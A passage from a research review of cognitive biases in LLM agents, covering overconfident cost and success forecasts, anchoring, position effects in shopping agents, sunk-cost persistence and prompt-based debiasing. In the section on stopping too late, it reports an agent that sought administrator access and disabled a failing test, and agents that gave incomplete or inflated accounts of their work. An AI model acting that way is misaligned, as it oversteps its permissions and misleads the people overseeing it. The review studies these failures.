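Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the same optimism in forecasts that agents made during a task. They first let an agent run without a budget limit. Then they replayed the record up to each turn, told the same model how much it had spent so far, and asked it to estimate a range for the remaining cost. The model could also declare the task impossible. They tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, bug fixing and a simulated warehouse.

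In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the true cost was above the predicted range more often than below it. A calibrated forecaster with narrow ranges might miss often, but it should miss about equally on both sides. In successful runs, the ranges contained the true cost at most 50% of the time.

These results extend those of Bai and colleagues in two ways. Lin and colleagues count only the fresh tokens at each turn, so re-reading the conversation can't fully explain the optimism. The warehouse agents estimated dollars, weeks and storage space, so the optimism isn't specific to tokens. For the dollar costs, extrapolating from the average spending per turn so far was often about as accurate as the agent's own estimate. This rule uses the agent's record in the current task instead of its plan for the remaining work.

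No study in this group had the same agent forecast both time and token use on the same tasks, so the contrast between time and token forecasts could partly come from differences in models, harnesses and tasks.

### Success: forecasts before the work and reviews after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of success on 100 difficult coding tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, a set of code changes meant to solve it. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success at different points. Some saw only the task and the existing code, while others reviewed the finished patch with either a neutral prompt or instructions to look for bugs. None could run the tests that decided whether the patch worked.

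| Model | True success rate | Forecast before the work | Review of the patch | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far too high. Hedging toward 50% would raise forecasts on hard tasks like these, but not to averages of 60% or more. The agents also seem to be overconfident whether or not they are reviewing their own model's work. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, but Gemini's estimates were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. Both models were overconfident about their own patches and each other's, whereas Buehler's observers were too pessimistic about other people.

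Forecasts can be too high on average and still separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Before the work | Review of the patch | Review looking for bugs |
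|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Forecasts made before the work did slightly better than ordinary reviews in all three models, although the reviewers had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewers anchor on a plausible patch. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. The reviewer found the finished patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. A wrong patch can look as coherent as a right one. The forecaster had no patch to inspect and had to think about what made the task difficult.

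Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT's fell about equally on failures (12 points) and successes (11 points), so the prompt did not make GPT better at recognizing bad patches. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those two models apparently found some real faults, although these differences are not statistically significant either. For one small patch that failed, the ordinary reviewer's estimate was 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch 25%.

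For GPT, a simple correction after the fact worked better than the bug prompt. Platt scaling fits a curve that turns a stated estimate s into a corrected probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

The constants a and b are fitted to tasks with known outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the stated and actual success rates. For GPT, the error was 0.42 with ordinary reviews, 0.30 with the bug prompt and 0.01 after Platt scaling. GPT's estimates were 38 points too high on average. The bug prompt removed only about 12 of those points, whereas Platt scaling could remove all of them.

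Corrected forecasts with an error of 0.01 may still not be very useful. A forecaster who gave every task a 35% chance would have an error of 0 in this sample but couldn't tell good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order as long as a is positive, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58.

### What agents learn during the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident when predicting its success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

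They then offered models nine tasks per trial, one after another, and kept each model's earlier decisions and results in the conversation. A task paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. This comes closer to the human planning fallacy than a forecast in a fresh session, because the model has a track record it could use.

After nine offers, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from the record to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its expected profit stayed near zero. Sonnet's stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it acted more cautiously than its forecasts alone would suggest. All the models made roughly rational choices given their stated probabilities and attitudes to risk.

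Working on a longer task did not reliably correct overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, estimates fell during the work. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. But its estimates dropped more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). The prompts may explain part of the difference from Barkan's results. Kaddour's agents reviewed another agent's unfinished work and were told to look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan's judged their own progress.

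Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% when the work was three quarters done and 61% when the patch was finished, although the underlying success rate was the same. The difference may be due to the patch being complete or to the change in the prompt, which no longer mentioned confusion.

Lin and colleagues found that agents were slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ending a run the first time the model rated the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

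More evidence can improve an agent's forecasts when the agent can see the result of its work. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models carried out household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting a key on a table. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier step without an error message. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the work went on. But the models increasingly overestimated how much they had already done, often reported progress when nothing had changed, and remained overconfident. A robot can look at the table to check for the key, while Kaddour's reviewers had to judge a patch without running it. That could explain why later judgements were more accurate in *EmbodiedMonitor* but not in Kaddour's study.

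Other recent work mostly finds overconfidence too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on average predicted higher scores for themselves than they achieved. More information reduced the error, but more reasoning made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5 is an exception in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's program-rebuilding study, where it usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. But it scored 96.8% on average, so it had little room to overestimate. Sol averaged 82% and consistently overestimated, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%.

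### Three explanations and how they relate to focusing

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Explanation | Time | Tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts from human working times | Too high | No prediction | No prediction |
| The imagined plan leaves out steps | Too low | Too low | Too high |
| A plausible result is in view | No prediction | No prediction | Too high after the work |
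| Usual finding | Too high | Too low | Too high |

The first two can both be true, even though they make opposite predictions about time. Suppose a task takes an agent 40 steps of 10 seconds each, which is just under 7 minutes. If the agent imagines only 20 steps but assumes a human pace of one minute per step, it will forecast 20 minutes. That is three times the actual time, even though the plan leaves out half the steps. The same plan would make its token forecast too low, because people don't measure their work in tokens, so there is no human figure to raise the estimate. This is a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by asking agents to forecast the number of steps as well as the time.

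Agents that start from human working times have a mistaken belief about their speed, which has little to do with focusing. This explanation doesn't require their forecasts to change when the prompt draws attention to something else. GPT-5's tendency to treat difficult tasks as slow ones is similar. It may give difficulty too much weight, but Garikaparthi didn't test whether its forecasts change when the prompt draws more attention to difficulty.

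Leaving out steps more closely resembles focusing. The forecaster would be thinking about the plan and overlooking repeated edits, failed commands and dead ends. But the agents in these studies always forecast under similar conditions, so we don't know whether attention to the plan caused the omissions. An agent might not know how often it repeats itself. One piece of evidence points the other way. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early studies, Sol forecast longer times when it could read a program's documentation or try the program out. The extra detail seems to have brought more work to mind, as in the unpacking effect, and it worsened forecasts that were already too long.

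The plausible patch is the closest match. Two reviewers see the same patch and can read the same code, but only one reviewer's prompt directs attention to possible faults. Their estimates differ by 12 to 15 points on average. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) similarly proposes that agents in shopping and household simulations are highly confident because they tend to justify actions they have committed to. In both cases, the forecaster would be giving too much weight to reasons in favor of the result in front of it.

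Kaddour and colleagues' experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A request to find bugs is also a hint that there are some, so a reviewer could reasonably lower its estimate before reading any code. GPT's estimates dropped almost uniformly, which looks like this kind of response. The reviewers asked to find bugs also took more steps, 23.4 on average compared with 12.7, so they may have learned more about the patch.

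A cleaner test would randomly assign reviewers to list either the merits or the faults of a patch, tell them that the assignment was random, and allow them the same number of steps. If their estimates still differed, attention would explain the difference much better than a hint or extra work would. Researchers could study forecasts made before the work starts in a similar way. An agent would write a plan, then forecast the steps, minutes, tokens and chance of success in new sessions, some of which show the plan and some of which don't. If focusing on the plan makes the agent overlook the rest of the work, showing the plan should lower its forecasts of steps and tokens and raise its forecast of success.

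## How a biased estimate affects an agent's plan

An agent's forecast does harm only if it changes what the agent does. The models in Barkan and colleagues' study made roughly rational choices based on forecasts that were too high, so a biased estimate can lead to a bad decision even when the reasoning that follows is sound. Bias can also affect a choice without any stated forecast, for instance when a shopping agent picks whatever is at the top of the page.

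The table lists five decisions in a typical job. Most of the safeguards are suggestions that nobody has tested.

| Decision | How a bias could enter | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | The agent overlooks ways to fail, or a label draws attention to one option | Success rates from similar jobs; showing the options in several orders |
| Dividing a budget | Cost forecasts are too low, or past spending attracts more spending | Releasing the budget in stages |
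| Delegating | A first guess or opening price anchors the other agent | Having the other agent make its own estimate first |
| Stopping | Earlier work keeps the agent on a dead-end path | A limit set in advance; an accepted way to hand the job back |
| Reporting | A plausible result looks like a finished one | Tests that the agent can't edit; a list of what it didn't verify |

### A ten-step plan

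Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must work, and each works 90% of the time. The plan then succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If an agent overestimates each step's success rate by 7 percentage points, at 97%, it will overestimate the plan's success rate by 39 points, at 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

Now suppose the agent could choose a three-step plan that pays $60 instead of $100.

| | Ten steps, $100 | Three steps, $60 |
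|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 35% | 73% |
| True expected payment | $35 | $44 |
| Chance the agent believes | 74% | 91% |
| Expected payment the agent believes | $74 | $55 |

The agent picks the long plan and loses about $9 on average. The long plan is better only if it pays at least 1/0.9⁷ = 2.09 times as much as the short one, but the agent thinks 1/0.97⁷ = 1.24 times is enough. Its overconfidence changes the decision only when the ratio of the payoffs is between these two numbers. If the long plan paid three times as much, for example, the agent would choose correctly despite being equally overconfident.

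A checkpoint after step three would find a failure in 27% of runs, but the agent expects one in 9%. Each failure caught there avoids seven useless steps, so the check saves an average of 1.9 steps per run, while the agent expects it to save 0.6. If the check takes as much work as one step, the agent will skip it, so overconfidence can lead the agent to skip a check that would reveal that overconfidence. If the agent runs the check and can redo the first three steps once after a failure, the plan's chance of success rises from 35% to 44%.

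Passing the checkpoint once is weak evidence of the true success rate. A pass is 1.25 times as likely if the steps work 97% of the time as if they work 90% of the time, so it slightly supports the agent's mistaken belief in the 97% figure. A record of many runs is more useful. In 20 runs, the agent should see about five failures at the checkpoint, compared with the roughly two it expected.

However, a pass changes the best choice. With seven steps left, the long plan has a 48% chance of success and is worth $48, while starting the short plan is worth $44. Continuing a half-finished plan can be sensible because less of it remains.

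The cost of a failure also depends on how the steps are connected. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how many actions an agent must recheck, on average, when a random one breaks:

1 + R/n

Here n is the number of actions, and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. The answer is 5.5 for ten actions in a single chain and 3 for two separate chains of five.

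Real checkpoints are less reliable than the one in this example. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested software that read the record of an unfinished coding attempt and decided whether to start again. The software beat restarting at random by at most 1.98 percentage points, and the gain came from choosing which tasks to restart, not from telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A checkpoint should therefore test the work itself where possible.

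Judging a plan by how sensible it looks isn't enough. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given accurate human-written plans completed only 38.5% of them.

No single experiment seems to have measured both the bias in an agent's forecast and the loss it causes. Researchers could have an agent forecast its chances of success on two plans, replace the forecasts with accurate ones in a random half of the runs, and compare the agent's choices and payments between the two halves. The experiments below mostly measure agents' actions but not the forecasts behind them.

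### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop on a simulated website. Each agent had two product pages open in its browser and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers added labels such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product or to neither. Thirty people faced the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being picked. In the last column, both products had the same rating and price.

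| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Label | Label, products matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people, but much of this apparent bias could be reasonable. The agents knew nothing about the user's tastes, and choosing the better-rated of two similar products is a good rule when shopping for a stranger. People vary more because they have their own tastes. In the unmatched pairs, labels had a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models than on people. Labels mattered most when the products were otherwise equal, when an agent loses little by following them.

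Letting the order of the products influence the choice is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first, but only four of the 17 models had a significant order effect in the unmatched pairs. In the matched pairs, most of the 17 did, usually in favor of the second product.

Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt produced the result closest to a focusing illusion. When the prompt said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always followed the expert label and mostly ignored price and rating. Statements about price or ratings had similar effects. But the sentence about expert recommendations was also real information about the user, and there is no measurement of how much weight such a user would want the label to have.

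Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested three models on pages with eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions and labels and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated a coefficient β for each feature, which changes the odds of a purchase as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^β

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" had a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds that the agent chooses a product by 2.9. If the agent would otherwise choose the product 10% of the time, the label raises that to 24%. From the same 10% baseline, the label raised the rate to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9% with all three models.

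A product's position mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by 17%.

The effect of position largely remained when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, and it also appeared when the agents read a plain text list. This suggests that the agents weren't only using position as a hint about popularity, though it can be a useful one on real websites, where the top row often holds popular products. In a simpler test, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the discount was small. Beliefs about hints can't justify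 that error, because the products differed only in price.

These models are from 2025, and the size of such effects can change quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. Neither experiment included a preselected option, such as a ticked box for insurance, so the effect of defaults on shopping agents is still unknown.

### The first search result

The order of search results also affects newer models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events. Each model could search a small collection of documents and open the results. The first page of results always contained one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer, and they swapped the order of the two.

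Putting the wrong document first increased how often models gave the wrong answer, by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the agent had all the evidence in its prompt from the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. A test in which models only judge evidence in a prompt could therefore miss a large effect in agents.

The two tasks were not equally hard, however. The agents had only three tool calls, enough to search once and open both documents, which contradicted each other. In Xiao and Yu's worked example, the full evidence was three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent that saw one of each had no majority to follow and may have used their order to break the tie. Several models often declined to choose, which was probably the best response.

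Opening the right document helped some models much more than others. With the wrong document first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. (The automatic score can also count an answer that merely mentions the wrong name.)

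### Opening prices in negotiations

When an agent bargains for a user, the other side can choose the anchor. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from online classified ads, twice per item. In one condition, the seller's prompt told it to start above its target price. The researchers scored the buyer's result as

u = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

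A score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the highest price it should accept. The researchers set this limit only for scoring and did not show it to the buyer.

When GPT-4o played both buyer and seller, the buyer's average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 if the seller started high. Given how the study set the limit, this drop equals about a quarter of the gap between the two sides' target prices, or about $260 for an apartment with targets of $2,550 and $1,530. In the study's example negotiations over this apartment, the agreed price rose from $2,150 to $2,450.

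Warning the buyer about the tactic raised its score only to −0.35. Reasoning helped, but not always. Without a warning, a high opening offer lowered the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by 0.40, about as much as GPT-4o's (0.38). With a warning, o1's score fell by 0.20 and GPT-4o's by 0.32. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 both with and without the warning.

Some of the higher prices may not be due to anchoring. The instruction could have made the seller tougher throughout the negotiation, and a high opening price is also some evidence of what the seller will accept. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) varied who made the first offer and found that buyers paid less on average when they went first. The opening offer may also affect some terms of a deal more than others. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*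 (2026) found that payment terms stayed closer to the opening offer than quantities did, although these correlations don't establish a cause.

A user who relies on the agent's report may not notice the loss. In 32 of 50 cases that Takenami and colleagues examined, the GPT-4o buyer rated its satisfaction higher after the high opening price, although it had paid more. They suggest that the seller's concessions made the negotiation look like a success. Comparing the agreed price with prices for similar items would be a better check than asking the agent how the negotiation went.

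### Continuing a failing plan

Escalation of commitment, also called the sunk-cost effect, is putting more money into a failing investment because of what has already been spent on it. In Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive dividing $20 million between two divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. When that division had done poorly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment gave more when they had made the first investment themselves. As an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division. Bose likewise did not find the effect in gpt-oss-120B.

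In Barkett and colleagues' experiments, two models deciding as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average, but it may just have played the role well, since the character had a financial interest in supporting the division. All of these results came from written scenarios in which the models had no actual work to abandon.

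Xiao and Yu measured escalation in agents' actions. They gave search agents a history of ten searches along a dead-end path, then checked whether the agents switched to a productive one. Comparison runs began with an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history and 23.5% after the dead-end history. For seven other models, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Opus 5. MiniMax showed no difference.

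Commitment to past work may not be the cause of this apparent sunk-cost effect. The agents were no more likely to stay on the path when the prompt presented the earlier work as their own than when it presented it as another assistant's. The dead-end documents also contained leads that a reasonable investigator might follow, and the prompt included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off. A simpler explanation is that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their context. If so, starting over without the old notes might help more than passing them to a new agent.

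*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested Qwen3 32B on a task from research on human sunk costs. The model persisted with goals after better ones became available, to a similar degree as people.

### Stopping too late

An agent that has already succeeded may also keep working too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in its main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful coding runs came after the first correct patch. Some of these steps were useful checks, since the agent couldn't know that its patch was correct. But later edits sometimes broke the patch.

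Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models coding tasks that were impossible to finish without outside help, for example because the source files were read-only, and limited each run to 80 steps. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent saw enough evidence to conclude that it needed help, but about a third still used all 80 steps. In one run, the agent had enough evidence by step five but kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

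Giving agents a tool to ask a person for help reduced the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. This suggests that many agents continued because they had no clearly acceptable alternative rather than because they expected to succeed. A better forecast of success might have made little difference to them. The tool didn't help every model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it.

An agent that stops in time may still report its work poorly. The requests for help nearly always identified the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and verified. A person who takes over such a job may assume that untested changes work, which would make the next plan too optimistic as well.

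### Ignoring elapsed time

An agent can also rely too much on information that was correct when it collected it. A stock price from two hours ago is out of date, while the radius of the Earth is not. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc from 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up. They varied the time before the user's last question, and at least five people judged whether the agent should look again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed and scored 18 models by

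alignment = ½ × (share of needed lookups made + share of unneeded lookups avoided)

A model that never looks anything up again scores 50%, the same as guessing. No model scored more than slightly above 55% without timestamps, or above 65% with them. With timestamps, most models made more lookups, but they did so whether or not people wanted one.

The Qwen3 models repeated a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases, which suggests why they made the error, and reasoning barely improved their scores. Models also made more lookups in longer conversations, as if they judged the age of information by the number of messages that followed it. This resembles focusing, because the earlier answer is in view and the passage of time is easy to overlook. But the experiment didn't vary how prominent the earlier answer was, so the results don't establish that attention caused the error.

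A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini but few other models, and further training helped much more. For information that expires quickly, the harness could also force a new lookup after a fixed time. TicToc measures agreement with people, not how much harm mistakes cause. For example, an outdated price matters much more just before a purchase than in casual conversation.

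### Programmers and their assistants

A person who works with a model can correct its errors or add to them. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professional developers program with AI assistants for an hour each. They classified 2,013 actions and labeled 48.8% of them as biased. Actions involving the assistant were significantly more likely to be biased than others. (The paper gives a figure of 56.4% for this, but describes it in one place as the share of assistant-related actions that were biased and in another as the share of biased actions that involved the assistant.)

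Instant gratification was the most common category in work with the assistant, affecting 19.3% of these actions. Fixation led to the most reversed actions, meaning those that developers later had to undo, redo or discard. These reversals are a useful sign of wasted work, but the rest of the evidence depends on researchers' judgments about what counts as biased. The study had no comparison group working without an assistant, so it can't show that assistants cause the biases.

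In some runs of Xiao and Yu's experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm not sure — can you check?" This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, largely because the model found documents supporting the right answer less often. Opus 5 was unaffected. Something similar could easily happen when a developer suspects the wrong file. The assistant would search where the developer pointed and find something plausible, and the developer would become more confident. Nobody has yet measured this whole sequence. Developers could partly avoid the problem by describing the symptom without their own theory, although a correct theory would often save time.

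### When feedback can correct a bad forecast

A wrong forecast often does little damage when the agent can test its work and try again. An agent that is too confident about a patch can run the tests, see them fail and fix the patch. Its overconfidence then wastes some time, but may be useful if it leads the agent to attempt a difficult task that it eventually solves.

Feedback helps only if the agent seeks it and uses it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents often didn't inspect the current situation before acting, even though they could, and committed to impossible or potentially dangerous actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* found that web agents often repeated failed actions despite feedback. Failures can also make later work worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this in a simulated household by adding failed actions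 to agents' histories and removing them. Keeping the failures lowered later success, even after accounting for the length of the history. Deleting every failure may not solve the problem, since the agent might then repeat them.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a payment, accepting an offer or deleting the only copy of a file. If step four of the ten-step plan overwrites the original data, an agent that finds an error at step ten can't go back and redo the first three steps. The checkpoint has to come before step four, and software outside the agent should probably enforce it, because an overconfident agent may skip it. The planning study similarly recommends using separate software to block actions whose requirements aren't met. Such software can check whether a payment is within the budget, but it can't easily assess whether the purchase is a good idea.

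Almost all of these experiments used simulated shops, invented documents or test copies of software. They show that order, labels, opening prices and earlier work can change what agents do, but not how often this causes lasting losses for real users.

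## Debiasing by prompt: which methods from psychology transfer

The simplest way to try to correct a biased forecast is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Psychologists have spent decades looking for instructions that make people's judgments less biased, and most of these are easy to give to a model. So far, few have improved models' forecasts by much, and some have made them worse.

An instruction can improve a model's forecasts without making the model any better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If the forecasts are all 10 points too high, for example, any instruction that lowers them by a few points will help. The same instruction would hurt a model whose forecasts are too low.

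### Fifty-five forecasting prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The questions resolved after the models' training data ended. In the control prompt, the researchers simply requested a probability. Each of 37 other prompts added or changed one thing.

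They calculated each forecast's Brier score, then subtracted the control prompt's score for the same model and question. A negative difference means the forecast was more accurate than the one from the control prompt. The table shows the prompts closest to the methods in this section.

| Method | Instruction to the model | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
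| Warning | Don't let initial values influence you | +0.001 |
| Warning | Don't favor round numbers | +0.011 |
| Considering the opposite | List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Considering the opposite | Imagine how the event happened, and how it didn't | −0.008 |
| Listing other factors | Consider whether you overlooked anything | −0.005 |
| Base rates | Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
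| Base rates | Combine several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Breaking into parts | Estimate each time period separately | −0.008 |
| Breaking into parts | Estimate each component, then combine | +0.008 |
| Breaking into parts | Start from a prior and update it step by step | +0.030 |
| Frequencies | Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | −0.014 |
| Several estimates | Write three answers and find the most consistent | +0.009 |
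| Several estimates | Write five answers and pick the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only two prompts differed significantly from the control. Updating a prior step by step and picking the best of five answers both made predictions worse. In a simpler analysis that didn't account for answers to the same question tending to be alike, predictions improved significantly with the frequency prompt, the first base-rate prompt, and one that had the model name a general principle first. Offering the model a $100 tip didn't help in either analysis.

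Even when prompts improve forecasts, the gains are small. On average, the frequency prompt improves the Brier score by less than lowering a forecast from 40% to 38% does when the event doesn't happen (about 0.016).

The main analysis may understate the evidence for the helpful prompts. Schoenegger and colleagues report a z-ratio of −2.56 for the frequency prompt, which corresponds to a p-value of about .01. But they list the p-value as .128 before correction for multiple comparisons and .774 after, so they seem to have applied the correction twice. Applying it once gives .128, which is still not significant.

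Part of the gain could also be a uniform shift. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt and 42.7% with the frequency prompt. If every forecast changes by d, the Brier score changes by

d² + 2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened)

If a third of the events happened, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would improve the score by about 0.006, slightly less than half of the frequency prompt's gain.

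A second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the promising instructions from the first study, while others came from earlier papers or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. None helped significantly after correction. Combining the base-rate and frequency instructions lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the score by only 0.004, so lower forecasts were not reliably better. A prompt written by expert human forecasters, which had the model revise its odds under several related assumptions, worsened the score by 0.023.

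All six models date from 2024 and had no access to news, so current models with search tools may respond differently.

### Warning about the bias

Warning people about an error often isn't enough for them to guard against it. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people evaluate research on the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from favoring the studies they agreed with.

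The three warnings in the forecasting study did no better. The warning about overconfidence did not make the forecasts less extreme. They were on average 13.7 points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 without it. Lou and Sun's instruction to ignore a hint also failed to remove anchoring.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested a warning on GPT-5.4. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam. Their measure is

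skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

GPT-5.4's average skew was +10. A positive skew means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but a model that gave a hopeless company a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would have a skew of 0. The measure is more relevant to focusing than that name suggests, because a question draws attention to the outcome it names.

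Cho and Koshiyama warned the model that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. GPT-5.4's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop they describe as about a third of its skew. But the average doesn't show whether the model lowered only its estimates of success, as the warning implied it should, or all its estimates. The same warning could easily make Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 less accurate, because their skews were already negative (−5.1 and −7.7). A user would have to know which way a model errs before writing such a warning.

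Models can also overcorrect for hindsight bias, the error in which people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Jhang told models the outcome of a situation, then asked them to set it aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than when they hadn't known it. The difference was about 4 points for Gemini at its high reasoning setting. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. Jhang doesn't identify the cause of the low estimates, and the wording of the question may have contributed.

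An instruction that mentions no bias may work better for anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* ran five of Malberg and colleagues' anchoring tests on seven models. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five tests, while longer reasoning did not reliably lower it. This is surprising, since restating a number should draw more attention to it. With only five tests, the reduction falls just short of significance (p = .057).

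### Considering the opposite

People tend to look for reasons that support their first idea, so asking them for reasons against it should help. In the death-penalty experiment, people were less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that car experts anchored less on a suggested price when they had to think of reasons why it was wrong.

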